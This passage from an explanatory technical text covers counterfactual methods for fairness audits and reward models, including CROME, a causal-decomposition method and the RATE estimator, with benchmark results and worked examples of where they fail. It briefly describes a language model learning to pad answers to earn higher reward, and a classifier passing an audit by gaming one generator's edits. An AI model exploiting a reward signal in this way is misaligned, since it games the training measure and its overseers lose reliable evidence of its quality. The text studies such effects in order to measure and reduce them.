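| View-flipped counterfactuals | 8.5% | 11.5% | 0.712 |

Only the counterfactuals brought the rate close to its unbiased level. The untreated rate at the strongest bias is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 20 points across folds, but the difference is still large. Accuracy on real images hardly changed, so the evidence of improvement comes almost entirely from generated images.

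The audit therefore has to use a different generator from the one that supplied the training images. Otherwise a classifier could pass by learning to keep its predictions the same under that generator's edits. In the running example, CRM leaves the predictions for real people as unfair as before if every generated case falls outside the real data. An audit with the same generator would still give a total effect of 0, when the correct generator would give 3.5.

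Xing and colleagues used separate generators for this reason. But both were versions of RadCF that differed mainly in how the team adapted them to the dataset, so they may share some errors. Using a different type of generator for the audit would make it stronger.

Classifiers used to evaluate generated images also need an outside check. When RadCF added or removed fluid, the study's own classifier detected the requested change in 65.9% of images, while six public classifiers detected it in 32.0% to 47.2%. All six ranked the generators in nearly the same order, so their ranking is more trustworthy than any single detection rate.

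### Counterfactual pairs for reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. Developers usually fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to earn high scores. If the answers people prefer tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the language model may learn to pad its answers.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present CROME, a training method that adds two kinds of generated pairs. To make a causal pair, a language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an existing answer to be better or worse on one of those attributes, and the better version is labeled as preferred.

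Rewriting also changes attributes it was not meant to change. A clearer answer may be longer, so causal pairs alone could still teach the reward model to favour length. CROME's neutral pairs put the same two answers under an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so the pair is labelled a tie, and the reward model should learn not to reward the extra length. The developer does not need to know which superficial attributes the rewrite changed.

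Write Δ for the difference between the two scores and σ for the logistic function, which turns Δ into a probability of preference. The loss for each kind of pair is

Preference: −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the better answer's score minus the worse one's

Tie: −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The first falls as the better answer's lead grows, and the second is smallest when the scores are equal.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried neutral pairs made by rewriting. A paraphrase meant to change only the style can accidentally change the content. Pairing answers with an unrelated question avoids this problem because it requires no further rewriting. However, the reward model is then trained on ties only with questions that the answers do not fit, which may be a weakness. A flexible model could learn to give equal scores in those cases and still reward length when the answers are relevant, so whether the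 training carries over to relevant answers has to be tested.

Reward models were trained on a public preference dataset and tested on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. The table gives the accuracy of one of these models, which is built on Gemma-2-9B and compares two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions.

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
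|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Across three base models and two ways of training each, CROME's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points above RRM's. The gains came mainly from safety and reasoning. CROME did worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six comparisons and on difficult chat in three.

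On reWordBench, which alters the wording or adds irrelevant text without changing the meaning, the Gemma-2-9B model outperformed the baselines on 21 of 23 alterations. This suggests that what the model learns from unrelated questions carries over to relevant ones. Every version with neutral pairs was more robust than a version with causal pairs alone. However, the best version on reWordBench used neutral pairs made by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content, so imperfect rewrites can still be useful.

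Srivastava and colleagues support the method with a theorem, but the theorem assumes that the counterfactuals are perfect and that quality does not affect any superficial attributes. The neutral pairs are meant for cases where these assumptions fail, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a later method that trains the reward model without counterfactual pairs. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer and use its error as an extra signal, because an answer that addresses the prompt should make the prompt easier to recover. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, though this gain is not directly comparable to CROME's because the training data differ. The signal can mislead because a refusal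 of a harmful request looks off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switch it off when it conflicts too strongly with the human label.

### Rewriting twice

Developers may also want to know how much a finished reward model rewards a single attribute, such as length or a positive tone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, estimate this with rewrites that they know to be imperfect. Write R(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x, and W for an attribute that is either present (1) or absent (0). The target is the average effect

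E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same answer that differ only in W.

The simplest estimate of an attribute's effect on reward compares the average reward of answers with the attribute to that of answers without it. This estimate is inaccurate if the two groups differ in other ways that affect reward, for example if negative reviews contain more typos. A second approach is to have a language model rewrite each answer, with instructions to change only the attribute, and compare each original with its rewrite. But rewrites can also change tone and length, and GPT-4o, which the team used, nearly always corrected typos without being asked.

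The rewriter failed the reversibility test for image generators. When the team changed the sentiment of a set of answers and then changed it back, the distribution of rewards did not return to where it started.

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, leaves the original out of the comparison. It compares the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite, so both texts have been through the same rewriter. Let Re(y, w) be the rewrite of y with the attribute set to w. With the prompt left out of the notation, each answer contributes

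If W = 1: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

If W = 0: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Averaging the first line gives the effect among answers that have the attribute, and averaging the second gives the effect among those that lack it. The overall estimate is the mean of these two averages, weighted by group size.

The method rests on two assumptions:

1. The rewriter's unintended changes come from the same distribution whichever way it changes the attribute.
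2. The reward is a sum, R₁(x, w, z) + R₂(x, ξ), where ξ stands for the features that the rewriter may change by accident and z for those it leaves alone.

For an answer with W = 1, the first rewrite then has reward R₁(x, 0, z) + R₂(x, ξ′) and the second has R₁(x, 1, z) + R₂(x, ξ″). Since ξ′ and ξ″ have the same distribution, the R₂ terms cancel on average and leave R₁(x, 1, z) − R₁(x, 0, z). Because the reward is a sum, this difference is also the effect for the original text with its typos. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average and that its error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. They present the assumptions as one set of conditions under which the method works, and do not claim that real rewriters always meet them.

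They tested the method on film reviews, with an attribute that should not matter: whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. Two of their reviews had these rewards:

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

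Comparing the originals gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, as if opening with a vowel greatly lowered the reward. Comparing each original with its rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, an average of −1.0. The first rewrite scored higher only because GPT-4o had fixed the typos. RATE gives 0 for the first review and −0.1 for the second, an average of −0.05.

In the full experiment, the first two estimates also became more negative as the team put typos in a larger share of words, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

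For leading reward models, the simple comparison of groups gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One of the models was an attempt to remove several biases, including length bias, from another. RATE estimated a smaller reduction in length bias than the simple comparison did.

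### When the errors do not cancel

The first assumption fails when rewriting in one direction introduces different errors from rewriting in the other. In one sample from the RATE paper, the original answer lists what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" do. The rewrite for negative sentiment changes this to "unable to", which reverses the meaning. The rewards are 0.107 for the original, 0.039 for the rewrite and 0.109 for the rewrite of the rewrite. RATE counts the difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, although some of it is probably a penalty for a wrong or unhelpful answer.

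In such cases RATE can be worse than a single rewrite. Suppose that making an answer negative also makes it less accurate, which lowers its score by 0.5 points, and that making it positive restores the accuracy. RATE compares a positive rewrite with a negative one for every answer, so it overstates the effect of a positive tone by 0.5 points. The single-rewrite method uses a negative rewrite only for answers that were originally positive. If there are equal numbers of originally positive and negative answers, it overstates the effect by 0.25 points.

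Reber and colleagues suggest checking the method by strengthening the correlation between the attribute and another feature and seeing whether the estimate changes. This check would miss the error just described, because the estimate would be 0.5 too high at every level of correlation. The error would show up only where the true effect is known, as with the opening vowel.

Their finding on length is open to the same doubt. The rewriter has to add material to lengthen an answer and remove some to shorten it, so the unintended changes may well differ. They also applied RATE to a sentiment classifier, where length was expected to have almost no effect, and found an effect near zero. But a reward model's score, unlike a sentiment classifier's, probably depends on whether the added material is useful. The result on length bias is therefore less secure than the one on vowels.

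The second assumption fails when the unintended changes interact with the attribute. Suppose a positive tone adds 3 points in clean text, and typos subtract 2 points from a positive review but only 1 from a negative one. For a review with typos, the true effect of a positive tone is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. RATE instead estimates 3, the effect in clean text, because the rewriter has removed the typos from both versions.

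Both failures appear in the running example if the generator that adds 1.5 replaces the rewriter. It turns a score of 0.4 in group 0 into 1.9 in group 1, and then turns 1.9 into 0.9 in group 0. In the linear version, where the best predictor is 2x − a, the predictions for 1.9 and 0.9 differ by 1, the correct gap. Comparing 1.9 with the original 0.4 would have given 2. With the cubic equations, the same pair gives a gap of 6.13 instead of 2.68, because 1.9 and 0.9 are the scores of a different person, whose background factor is 0.9. In group 1, the method fails even in the linear version. A score of 1.4 correctly becomes 0.4, but then becomes 1.9, which gives a gap of 2 instead of 1.

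The errors cancel only in an average of signed differences. Total effect averages the absolute value of each person's difference, so an overestimate for one person cannot offset an underestimate for another. Plug-in counterfactual fairness requires the right counterpart for each applicant, which a second rewrite does not provide.
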